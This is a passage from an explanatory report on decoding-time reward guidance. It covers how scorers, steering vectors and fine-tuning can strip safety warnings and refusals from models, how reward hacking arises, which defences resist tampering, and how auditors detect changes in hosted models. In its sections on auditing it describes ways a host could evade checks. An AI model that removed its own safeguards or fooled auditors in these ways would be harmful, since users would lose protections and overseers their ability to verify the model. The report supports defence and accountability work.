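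A guide that contains dangerous knowledge is already dangerous without the open-weight model, since anyone who has it can query it directly. The larger model might still add planning and reasoning that a small guide lacks. How much it would add is unknown, and this matters for estimates of marginal risk.

### Pushing the score too hard

A reward model only approximates what its makers wanted, and the approximation fails at the extremes. Researchers call it over-optimisation or reward hacking when a search raises the score but lowers the quality that the score is meant to measure. Lin and Zhang observed this on the same reasoning test by varying the number of replies in best-of-n from 2 to 48. The winning reply's score kept rising with more replies, but accuracy rose at first and then fell. As the pool grows, the top-scoring reply is more likely to be one that the reward model has overrated,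 such as a fluent argument with a mistake in the middle.

Token-level guidance has a similar weakness, and it grows with guidance strength. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, prove that if every score is within $\eta$ of its true value, the errors can misplace at most

$$\tanh\!\left(\frac{\lambda\eta}{2}\right)$$

of the probability at a single step. For an error of 0.1, that is 10% at $\lambda=2$ and 46% at $\lambda=10$. This is a worst case, but a reply has hundreds of steps. If the shop turned its sales scorer up far enough, the assistant might answer a question about delivery times by praising drills.

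Over-optimisation also limits what a hostile deployer can get, because a reply can look compliant but be useless. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B solely to maximise harmful compliance, and its accuracy on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18%. The resulting model would attempt almost any request but perform badly. For their main results, they counted only attacks that lowered a model's accuracy by no more than a tenth of its original value. Harmfulness scores are hard to interpret without a check like this.

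### Losing safety by accident

Xiong and colleagues studied what happens when a well-meaning company steers a model for ordinary commercial reasons. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers, called a vector, to a model's internal activations while it writes. One vector, built from 100 harmless instructions, made models less likely to refuse. Another, built from 400 requests for JSON (a standard data format), made them better at producing valid JSON. The researchers tried both vectors on two Llama models and a Gemma model, each with seven or eight billion parameters, and then gave each model 400 harmful requests.

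The compliance vector brought very little benefit to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It cut refusals of harmless requests from 2% to zero, but raised harmful answers to harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%. That is perhaps unsurprising for a vector meant to discourage refusals, but the JSON vector, which had nothing to do with refusing, also raised harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat from zero to 11.5%. It made deliberate attacks more effective too. A program that rewrites harmful requests until one succeeds worked 77% of the time against the original Llama-2 model and 89% of the time against the version with the JSON vector.

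This may be because both vectors change the opening of a reply, and a reply that starts with a data structure can't also start with an apology. Xiong and colleagues also found that steering moved the model's internal representations of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones. In an early test, they reduced the damage by including harmful requests among the examples used to build the compliance vector.

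Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more willing to answer harmful requests, with little loss of ability. But even for harmless data, they tried 40 combinations of training settings and reported the most harmful acceptable result, so their figures show what could happen by accident with very unlucky settings.

Nobody appears to have run the equivalent experiment for reward guidance, with a benign scorer attached to a safety-trained model. In the closest experiment, Chittepu and colleagues used best-of-n to choose the most helpful replies from a three-billion-parameter Llama model, with no penalty for harm, and a separate scoring model rated the results as highly harmful. However, their starting model had learned to follow instructions from a general dataset, without separate safety training, so the experiment shows that a helpfulness score does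 not keep replies safe, but not that guidance undoes safety training. The JSON result is probably the better warning for the shop. A scorer that gives higher scores to short, cheerful openings could displace a warning or refusal even if it was never trained on dangerous requests.

### Guidance that makes a model safer

Einbinder and colleagues use guidance for the opposite purpose, to make replies safer. Ordinary guidance adjusts the probability of every token, even in replies that would have been safe without it, and each change risks making the reply less helpful or less natural. Their method, value-filtered decoding, leaves most tokens alone. A small classifier uses the frozen model's internal state to estimate the probability that the finished reply will be safe. The software draws a batch of candidate tokens from the model and keeps the first one whose estimate meets a threshold $c$.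 If none does, it keeps the one with the highest estimate.

A threshold makes it possible to limit unnecessary interference. Suppose the base model answers a given prompt safely with probability $p$. With a perfect classifier, the share of safe replies in which the filter would ever reject a token is at most

$$\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

If nine replies in ten are safe and the threshold is 0.3, the limit is under 5%. Raising the threshold to 0.5 makes the filter stricter and raises the limit to 11%. Real classifiers are imperfect, so Einbinder and colleagues also describe how to set the threshold using a separate collection of safe replies.

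They tested the method on prompts from three public safety datasets and compared it with controlled decoding, the value-function method that reweights every token. The table gives the share of replies that an AI judge considered harmless:

| Dataset | Unguided | Controlled decoding | Value-filtered decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% |
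| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% |

The filtered replies also stayed closer to what the unguided model would have written. However, the same Llama model labelled the classifier's training examples and judged the final replies, so the classifier was trained to the judge's standard, and human raters might have seen a smaller improvement. The comparison also used a mild setting for controlled decoding, chosen to make the two methods roughly comparable.

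Chittepu and colleagues' penalty for harm raises a different problem, which is how heavily to count it. Their method, Lagrangian reward augmentation, gives each reply the score

$$r(x,y)-w\,c(x,y)$$

where $r$ measures helpfulness, $c$ here measures harm, and $w$ is the weight of the penalty. Deployers usually pick such a weight by trial and error. With this method they instead decide how much harm to tolerate on average, and the software uses a small set of sample prompts to find the lowest weight that meets the limit. The search is quick because average harm never rises as $w$ grows.

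For the three-billion-parameter Llama model, the method's selected weight was 0.6. Raising it to 2.0 made replies less helpful and hardly any safer. Best-of-n with the selected weight gave more helpful replies than SafeDPO, a fine-tuning method, at a similar level of safety. Safe-RLHF, another fine-tuning method, did better than both. Token-level guidance reduced harm but made replies less helpful than those of the unguided model.

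These results depend on which judge rates the replies. When GPT-4o-mini judged the best-of-n replies, changing the penalty made almost no difference. Chittepu and colleagues point out that this judge tended to give helpfulness and harmlessness similar marks, so it was badly suited to detecting a trade-off between them. Their explanation is plausible, but they had reason to favour it because the result was disappointing. The limit also applies to average harm, so a rare but very harmful reply could still get through.

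Guidance can also help against deliberate attacks. Lin and Zhang gave an eight-billion-parameter Llama model harmful requests, using an attack designed to get past its refusals. The attack succeeded 54.0% of the time without guidance, 34.3% with best-of-64 and 26.2% with their own method. Refusals of harmless requests also fell, from 6.0% to 3.6%. The benefit was much smaller for a three-billion-parameter model with a weaker reward model, where attack success fell from 67.8% to 59.4%.

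Protective guidance has the same limits as other guidance. It can select a safe reply only if the model is able to write one, and its scorer makes mistakes. It is also part of the serving layer, so it protects users only while the deployer keeps it switched on.

### Guidance compared with other ways of changing a model

Guidance isn't the easiest way to weaken a model's safeguards. Prompting needs no technical skill. Fine-tuning needs some, but Casper and colleagues note that even an attack with thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Teaching a model a subject it doesn't know takes longer. The most intensive attacks in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips.

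| Method | Skill | Cost | Can it add knowledge? | How to undo it | Trace left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Ordinary writing | Almost nothing | Yes, whatever fits in the prompt | Delete the prompt | Text in settings or logs |
| Activation steering | Programming, with access to the model's internals | A few hundred examples and little computing | Very little | Remove the vector | A small file and altered serving software |
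| Guidance | Programming, and finding or training a scorer | Little or no training, but extra computing for every reply | Only what the scorer or its inserted tokens supply | Disconnect the scorer | A scorer and its settings, with the weights unchanged |
| Fine-tuning | Some machine-learning experience | Minutes to many hours of training, then no extra cost per reply | Yes, with enough suitable data | Return to the original weights | A new or additional weights file |

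The entries are typical cases. Ready-made tools reduce the skill needed for every method, and a deployer can combine them.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested whether defences against fine-tuning also stop attacks that alter prompts or internal representations but leave the weights unchanged. It covered three open-weight models with between one and nine billion parameters. One had undergone a form of safety pretraining, and another had a safeguard meant to make the model useless if it underwent harmful fine-tuning. The defences proved brittle, and harmful replies increased substantially. The study did not test reward guidance.

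No one has directly measured how well adversarial guidance works on large models. Hossain and colleagues' benchmark covers changes to weights and internal representations, and Xiong and colleagues studied steering vectors. The experiments that used guidance to reverse a model's behaviour dealt with traits such as the sentiment of film reviews, on models as old as GPT-2. Any claim about how well a hostile scorer would work against a current model with hundreds of billions of parameters is therefore an inference.

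It is reasonable to assume that guidance can weaken refusals in large models, but not that it does so as well or as cheaply as fine-tuning. Exact guidance would produce the same behaviour as perfect retraining, and hostile retraining works very well. Refusals also seem to depend on a small number of early choices. But real guidance is far from exact, and scorers are often inaccurate on unfinished text. Hossain and colleagues also found that an attack on internal representations during use did less damage to seven- and eight-billion-parameter models than malicious fine-tuning did.

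### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers have tried to build safeguards that survive changes to the weights. In tamper-resistant training, a developer might simulate attacks and teach the model to withstand them. A related technique, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material.

Hossain and colleagues subjected 21 open-weight models, some with such defences, to nine kinds of tampering. They scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly they answered. For every model, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74 without much loss of ability. The researchers also applied seven defences to three models, and none reliably withstood the full range of attacks. A defence called TAR looked somewhat better on a Llama model released by TAR's developers, where it lowered the worst score by 0.12. But that model answered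 only about 18% of general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 45% for the undefended version.

The defences were more useful against weak attacks. They may prevent accidents, but they won't stop a determined person for long. In one test, only 2% of the training data was harmful, as might happen if a company fine-tuned a model on customer messages without checking them all. A carefully adjusted defence reduced Qwen3-8B's score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength fine-tuning, no version of the two defences in this test brought any model's score below 0.82. Casper and colleagues report that the best tamper resistance confirmed by outside testers lasts only several hundred training steps.

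### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

Another approach is to prevent a model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The stricter version of their filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training data. A less strict version used a classifier to recheck some of these documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

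The filtered models performed much worse on the dangerous topics but as well as the others on unrelated subjects. They remained resistant when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. Harmless fine-tuning didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking.

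Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, it predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute, compared with about one thirtieth after document filtering. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with only a slight loss in biology.

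Rathi and Radford needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens to restore the missing knowledge in this model as in one that had undergone unlearning, a process meant to erase knowledge after training. They also found that a model without medical knowledge learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, perhaps because unfamiliar material is easy to recognise.

Filtering the training data should be an especially strong defence against guidance, because an ordinary scorer can make a model more willing to answer but can't supply details the model never learned. However, neither study tested this with reward guidance, and both used small models and stand-ins for dangerous abilities. Casper and colleagues also mention that filtering the training data of OpenAI's gpt-oss proved ineffective, so it matters how the filtering is done.

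The main weakness of filtering is that a deployer can supply the missing information while the model is running. O'Brien and colleagues used another AI model to help write 1,000 biology questions, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper. Filtered models answered well when they could read the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood the combination of fine-tuning and supplied documents. A search tool or a long system prompt, both part of the serving layer, could provide such documents. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could find the information without the model. That is fair for a single fact, but for a complicated project, Casper and colleagues think a model that understands the field may use documents better than one that doesn't. They know of no direct test of this on large models.

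Filtering also works only for some kinds of harm. According to Casper and colleagues, it can keep out knowledge of a whole scientific field, but it does not produce durable safeguards for simpler tendencies such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests. It would not protect the customer with the patio heater, because the harmful reply needs no special knowledge. The model only has to write cheerfully about the heater and leave out the danger of carbon monoxide. A developer can't filter out the ability to omit information, so whether the warning reaches the customer depends largely on what the shop attaches to the model.

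## Telling whether behaviour comes from the weights or the serving layer

Suppose the customer with the conservatory complains that the shop's assistant never mentioned carbon monoxide. Someone then has to work out whether the developer's training, the modifier's fine-tuning or the shop's guidance suppressed the warning, often with only the assistant's replies as evidence. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) proves that replies alone cannot show which of them did.

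### Two systems with the same output

Camargo's result is more general than the match between exact guidance and perfect retraining, because it starts from the behaviour and not from a reward. Let $P(w\mid x)$ be the probability that the base model gives to token $w$ after the text $x$, and let $Q(w\mid x)$ be any distribution that someone would prefer. The only condition is that $Q$ gives probability only to tokens that $P$ could produce. Now guide the base model with the score

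$$s(w)=\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{Q(w\mid x)}{P(w\mid x)}$$

Adding $\lambda s(w)$ to a token's logit multiplies its probability by $e^{\lambda s(w)}$, so

$$P(w\mid x)\,e^{\lambda s(w)}=P(w\mid x)\cdot\frac{Q(w\mid x)}{P(w\mid x)}=Q(w\mid x)$$

$Q$ already sums to one, so the result needs no rescaling, and the guided model's output follows $Q$ exactly. (A token that $Q$ rules out gets a score of minus infinity, so in practice the software discards it.) Repeating this at every step also gives whole replies the right probabilities. A second system whose weights produce $Q$ directly, with no guidance, would give each reply the same probability as the guided model does, so an investigator could not tell the two apart however many questions they asked.

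In the drill example, guidance at $\lambda=2$ moved the probabilities of candour, neutrality and praise from 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 to 0.13, 0.35 and 0.52. Putting these numbers into Camargo's formula gives scores of about −0.83, 0.17 and 1.17. These are the shop's own scores of 0, 1 and 2 with 0.83 subtracted from each, which doesn't affect the probabilities. But a fine-tuned model with no scorer attached could have the same three probabilities and would then sell drills in the same way.

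Guidance is also harder to uncover than a system prompt. A persistent user can sometimes get a model to repeat its hidden instructions, but as Camargo points out, guidance adds no text to what the model reads.

### How far the result reaches

The proof shows that a suitable score exists, but not that anyone can find it. The formula requires $Q$, and a company that already had a model producing $Q$ would have little need for guidance. A guided model and a retrained one would probably differ somewhere, but an investigator would have to know which differences to look for. Camargo leaves such practical tests to future research.

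The paper is conceptual and reports no case of a provider secretly steering a model for commercial or political ends. Camargo's main commercial worry is "probability placement", in which an apparently neutral assistant has a hidden tendency to favour a sponsor's products.

Production systems already alter token probabilities, usually for more innocent reasons, such as watermarking text. In one common kind of watermark, a pseudorandom rule divides the vocabulary into preferred and other tokens at each step, and the software makes the preferred ones slightly more likely. Anyone who knows the rule can later count the preferred tokens in a text to estimate whether it came from that system. This is in effect guidance with a score that ignores meaning, so a rule against altering token probabilities would also ban these watermarks. Google's SynthID-Text, whose lead author, Sumanth Dathathri, had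 earlier led the work on PPLM, brought watermarking of token probabilities to large-scale use. It shows that a commercial service can adjust its token probabilities continually without an obvious loss of quality, but not that any service does so to promote products.

Other changes to the serving layer have affected how models behave. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached Grok users on X. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that kept Claude from sampling the most likely tokens. As a result, Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English prompts, and the bug went unnoticed for weeks. Users could see that something was wrong, but the explanations came from the companies.

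### Using the published weights as a reference

An investigator who suspects a closed model of having changed may have nothing to compare it with. With an open-weight model, they can download the original, ask it the same questions and measure the difference. One measure that Camargo suggests is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities:

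$$\delta=\frac{1}{2}\sum_w\left|P_{\text{served}}(w\mid x)-P_{\text{ref}}(w\mid x)\right|$$

For the drill, the distance is 0.57. In other words, 57% of the probability has moved from one kind of reply to another.

A gap this large shows that the shop's system doesn't behave like the original model, but it doesn't show why. Temperature alone can be ruled out because it can't change which option is most likely, and here the candid reply went from most likely to least likely. A system prompt, a fine-tuned copy, a steering vector or a scorer could still have caused the change, alone or together. Camargo therefore distinguishes detection, which establishes that behaviour has changed, from attribution, which establishes what changed it.

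Attribution is much easier if the shop cooperates, because an investigator can then switch off one component at a time and see when the warning returns. But most of the harm may come from the combination of changes. Suppose the original model warns about carbon monoxide in 98% of replies. That falls to 90% with only the modifier's fine-tuning, 85% with only the shop's guidance, and 30% with both. The modifier and the shop could each truthfully say that their own change did little harm by itself, and experiments alone wouldn't settle how to divide the blame.

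The investigator also needs the configuration that was running on the day of the complaint, because an operator can change its scorer every week while still advertising the same model.

### Auditing a model from outside

Most research on auditing hosted models concerns a simpler problem, in which a host charges for one model and secretly supplies a cheaper one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reseller charged the official GPT-5 price for answers that had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test of whether replies from the host and replies from a trusted copy of the model could have come from the same distribution.

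It is difficult to tell whether behaviour comes from the weights or the serving layer because even honest hosts don't all run a model in the same way. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 queries to hosted and local copies of two open-weight models, with settings that always pick the most likely token. The hosted and local outputs never matched exactly. Small numerical differences between chips and software can change a token, and every later token depends on it.

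Newer methods tolerate some of this variation:

| Method | What the auditor needs | Reported performance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting odd replies | Replies and a copy of the weights | False alarms in at most 6.9% of audits of any ordinary honest host; at least 69% detection in 13 of 16 tests where another model wrote a tenth of the replies | Under $0.16 in fees and 2 to 8 minutes on one data-centre chip per audit |
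| Watching near-ties | Replies only | AUC of 0.90 for small changes to a model | About $2.20 a year for hourly checks |
| Tracking log-probabilities | Log-probabilities for a few tokens | AUC of 0.92 for small changes to a model | $0.14 a year for hourly checks |
| Replaying the sampling | Weights, decoding settings and random seed | Near-perfect detection of heavy compression within 300 tokens | One pass of the model over each reply checked |

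AUC is the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher suspicion score than an unchanged one, so guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The two yearly costs are based on GPT-4.1 prices. None of these studies tested reward guidance, so we can only infer how well the methods would detect it.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first method in the table. The software calculates how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it. It then finds the temperature that best accounts for the whole batch and counts the replies that are still unusually surprising. It raises an alarm if there are more of these than the researchers would expect from a range of legitimate settings. The method had difficulty detecting closely related models. In one set of tests with long replies, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's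 own platform. The software detected the substitute at most 7% of the time, even when it wrote a quarter of the replies.

The same study shows how easily an auditor could blame the wrong part of a system. A host that openly adds its own system prompt was flagged in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with longer ones. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties out of their list of legitimate settings, the false alarm rate for the model developer's own service rose to 26.9% in one test. Mild guidance might instead go undetected. If it shifted every reply slightly, the software could misclassify it as an unusual temperature setting.

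The near-tie method detects changes over time. At the lowest temperature, a model should always pick its most likely token, but for some prompts two tokens are so close in probability that the choice varies. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 hosted models for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One host confirmed in its public changelog that it had replaced a Mistral model with one twice the size. Guidance would probably break ties too, but if a shop had used the same scorer from the first day, the method would find no change.

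### What log-probabilities reveal

A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability a model gives to a token. It is more informative than the token itself because the probability can change long before the model's choice does. In an earlier paper from the same group, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour and recorded the log-probabilities of the most likely first tokens. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

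Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Of the companies they asked about the changes, two did not reply and two would not give details. They could not tell from the data whether a company had changed the weights, the prompt or only the hardware. Only 23% of the working services they tried on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, provided log-probabilities.

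Log-probabilities for the full vocabulary could also help with attribution. A language model's last layers put its outputs on the surface of an ellipse with thousands of dimensions, and the ellipse's shape depends on the weights in those layers. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses this shape to identify which model produced an output. In a comparison of four open-weight models, the true source was always the closest match by several orders of magnitude.

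Guidance that adds scores to the logits should move the outputs off this surface. A system prompt should leave them on it, and so should fine-tuning that doesn't change the last layers. An investigator could therefore narrow down where a change occurred, which is impossible from text alone under Camargo's result. This use of the signature is untested. The check needs log-probabilities for thousands of tokens, but the services in the OpenRouter survey returned at most 20. The signature is also hard to forge only when the weights are secret, so a dishonest host of an open-weight model could send guided text with log-probabilities from the unguided model.

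### Replaying the random choices

Sampling software gets its randomness from a number generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. An auditor who knows the seed can therefore run the published weights on the same prompt and check whether the sampler should have chosen each token. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched when the host and the auditor used the same settings. Undeclared guidance should show up in this test because it changes which tokens the sampler chooses.

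They also tested a method that compares compressed records of the model's internal activations. It needed only two tokens to detect heavy compression, but it can't check how the text was sampled. A host could write any text, run it through the genuine model and submit the correct activations. Guided text from an unchanged model would pass this check for the same reason.

An auditor can replay the sampling only if the host accepts the auditor's seeds and discloses its sampling code. At temperature zero, sampling is not random, so an auditor can spot-check the output without a seed, but a host could behave honestly at that setting and dishonestly at others. Cai and colleagues raise a similar concern about well-known test questions, which a host could recognise and send to the genuine model.

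### Signed manifests and secure hardware

A host or deployer that wants to be accountable can keep evidence from the start. Camargo proposes a deployment manifest that identifies the weights, system prompt, retrieval system, steering methods and sampling settings. It gives a digest for each item, which is a short code calculated from the item's file. If anyone alters the file, the digest changes. The shop could sign and date each manifest without publishing its scorer. After a complaint, an authorised auditor could check which version was running and whether the shop had changed it since the last inspection.

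A signature shows who made a statement but doesn't prove it true. Attestation adds evidence from hardware: a protected part of the processor measures the loaded software and signs the result with a key kept inside the hardware. As Cai and colleagues observe, the auditor then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the host. In their test with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, this protection reduced the server's output by 15% when it handled one request at a time, but by less than 3% when it handled 64 at once, which is closer to commercial use.

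A mathematical proof of the whole calculation would remove the need to trust the manufacturer, but producing one takes far too long. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that the proof for a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 23 days to prepare and another 18 to complete.

The value of attestation depends on what it covers. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a signed record that links an output to the model, the inputs and the system prompt. For a guided model, the record would also have to cover the scorer and its strength. A digest of the weights alone would not reveal the guidance, because the weights are the ones the developer published. *AEX* (2026) presents a weaker scheme that works with existing services but doesn't establish which model ran.

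A company may not want outsiders to see its scorer. *Attestable Audit* (2026) offers a possible solution, though its example concerns secret model weights. Auditing software tests them inside a protected machine and certifies the result, such as a score for resisting malicious prompts, without revealing the weights. The firm that built the shop's scorer might use the same method to certify how often the scorer penalises safety warnings.

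Attestation can't show that a declared policy is acceptable. The shop could publish an accurate manifest for a scorer that rewards hiding a drill's faults, and the hardware would confirm that this scorer ran at the declared strength. Someone would still have to test the scorer and judge whether a shop should use it.

### Models running at home

Attestation is useful when an operator needs to convince someone, such as a customer or a regulator. A person running a model at home for their own use usually doesn't need to, and because they control the machine, they can use software that produces no attestation.

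*AttestLLM* (2025) describes a system for checking models on users' own devices. A protected area of the processor checks randomly chosen layers of the model for a hidden mark and can stop the application if the check fails. This could help a company protect its own app from tampering, but it would not stop the device's owner from downloading an open-weight model and running it in a different program. Even inside the app, the check would not reveal guidance, because guidance leaves the layers unchanged.

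Outside audits don't help much either, because auditors need a service they can query, often hundreds of times. If harmful text generated on a home computer turns up online, an investigator may have only that text, and many combinations of weights and guidance could have produced it.

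## Who is responsible under the EU AI Act when no weights change

Suppose an investigator establishes that the shop's scorer suppressed the carbon monoxide warning without changing the model's weights. Whether anyone broke EU law depends largely on who counts as a "provider", because the AI Act places most of its duties on providers. A business that changes someone else's model or system can become one. Attaching a scorer probably doesn't make the shop the provider of the language model, though this is arguable under the official guidance. Attaching one can make a business the provider of a high-risk system, such as a tool that ranks job applicants, but the high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027.

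### Models, systems and providers

The Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk explains in its questions and answers that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The shop's assistant is a system because it combines a rented model with a chat window, a system prompt and guidance.

The model rules concern general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts if it can generate language and its training took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. For many language models, a simple formula gives the approximate total:

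$$C\approx 6\,P\,D$$

Here $C$ is the training compute in FLOP, and $P$ and $D$ are the numbers of parameters and training tokens. When trained on about 17 trillion tokens, a model with one billion parameters reaches $10^{23}$ FLOP, and one with 100 billion reaches $10^{25}$. Above $10^{25}$, the Act presumes that a model is among the most capable and carries systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. Providers of these models have extra duties.

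Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current definitions. A provider develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. An organisation that puts a system into service under its own name for its own use is also a provider. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything except personal, non-professional activity, so a hobbyist running a model at home is not a deployer.

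The shop is a deployer in both senses. If it assembled the assistant and runs it under its own name, it is probably also the system's provider, but the provider of an ordinary chatbot has few duties. The shop would have many more if it became the provider of the underlying model.

### The one-third rule

The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider, so the Commission addressed this in its July 2025 guidelines. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

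A small company may not know how much compute the developer used. If it can't estimate the amount either, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP for any other model.

The Commission expects a modification of this size to change a model noticeably and to involve a large amount of new data. It also argues that the original developer couldn't reasonably foresee how such a modification would affect systemic risk. The threshold is relative because training on the same extra data takes more compute when the model is larger.

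When someone continues training a whole model, the number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so only the number of training tokens matters. If the developer used 15 trillion tokens, the modifier would need more than 5 trillion. The heaviest fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used 300 million, about 17,000 times fewer. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

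The compute test therefore misses most hostile fine-tuning as well as guidance, even when the fine-tuning greatly changes how a model behaves.

### How much compute a scorer takes

For a model trained with exactly $10^{25}$ FLOP, the line is about $3.3\times10^{24}$. Suppose the firm that supplies the shop's scorer trains a reward model with eight billion parameters on one billion tokens:

$$6\times(8\times10^{9})\times(1\times10^{9})=4.8\times10^{19}\ \text{FLOP}$$

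This is roughly 70,000 times below the threshold, and even this amount need not count. In an annex to the guidelines, the Commission defines training compute differently for models with and without systemic risk. For a model without systemic risk, only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters counts. Guidance updates no parameters, so its total is zero. For a model with systemic risk, the definition is broader and includes, for example, the compute used to generate private training data. But the Commission lets providers leave out the compute used to train auxiliary models, including reward models and value functions.

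The Commission was probably thinking of reward models that help to train a language model and are not used afterwards. A scorer that guides decoding remains part of the product, so a lawyer could argue that it is more than an auxiliary model. Counting its training compute would still make no difference to the shop, because $4.8\times10^{19}$ is far below the threshold.

One could go further and also count the compute used to train the language model from which the scorer started. The Commission counts this compute when a developer builds existing weights into a new model. If the scorer started as an eight-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, its total would be about $7.2\times10^{23}$ FLOP, only about a fifth of the threshold.

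If the shop's main model were smaller, also with eight billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the threshold would be $2.4\times10^{23}$, and the scorer's training compute would be three times that. But a table of word counts that steered the same model just as strongly would need no training, so even a complete count of the compute would be a poor measure of how much guidance changes a model's behaviour.

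The firm that made the scorer probably isn't the provider of a general-purpose model either. Turning the existing language model into a reward model took about 1/5,000 of the compute that the one-third rule requires. An ordinary reward model also produces a number rather than language, so it wouldn't normally count as general-purpose. Autoregressive reward models can generate language, so their makers would have to rely on the small amount of additional training to argue that they aren't providers.

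### Whether a hostile scorer changes systemic risk

The compute test exempts guidance during decoding, but the Commission calls that test only indicative. The underlying test is whether a change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A scorer that suppresses refusals mostly changes which requests a model refuses, so systemic risk is the only plausible ground for treating the scorer's user as a provider.

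The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines has stricter wording: modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* also reports that the rules cover modifiers only above that level. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, instead interprets the guidelines as making significant change the core test and the one-third figure a rule of thumb.

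CMS has the better reading of the text. The FAQ is a simplified explanation, and in it the Commission repeats that each case needs its own assessment and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The stricter reading has some support, however, because the Commission says that a model below the $10^{23}$ threshold can exceptionally count as general-purpose, but it states no such exception to the one-third rule.

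Even under the CMS reading, it is unclear whether removing refusals changes a model's systemic risk as the Act defines it. It arguably does. If a model can help with a biological attack but nearly always refuses, a scorer that stops it refusing makes harm more likely. The definition covers reasonably foreseeable harm to public health and security, and a scorer that thousands of people download could spread that harm widely.

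The Commission's treatment of safeguards weighs against the broader reading. A developer can't avoid the systemic-risk class by showing it has added safeguards, because in the Commission's view the model still poses the risk and the safeguards only help to manage it. If adding refusals doesn't remove a model's systemic risk, suppressing them arguably doesn't create any. A supporter of the broader reading could reply that this rule decides which developers have duties, and that a model can become more dangerous without changing class.

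The Commission would shift the duties to the modifier because the original developer couldn't have foreseen the change in risk. That reason also fits guidance during decoding badly, because any developer of an open-weight model can foresee that people will try to suppress its refusals, even if it can't predict which scorer they will use.

The duties would also be heavy for a small business that became the provider of a model with systemic risk. It would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, manage its risks and report serious incidents. The duties would be lighter for an ordinary general-purpose model, because the Commission limits a modifier's documentation to the modification itself.

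On balance, attaching its sales scorer is unlikely to make the shop the model's provider. The broader reading is more persuasive for a company that packages a model with systemic risk together with a scorer designed to defeat the model's safeguards, and offers the package to the public. But that company could publish only the scorer and leave users to download the weights themselves. No modified model would then be on the market, so the company would not be the provider of one.

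The Commission has promised to revise the guidelines as the technology and market develop, but it does not appear to have done so yet. Although Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two different dates in 2026 for the guidelines, it describes the $10^{23}$ threshold from July 2025.

### Becoming a provider without changing anything

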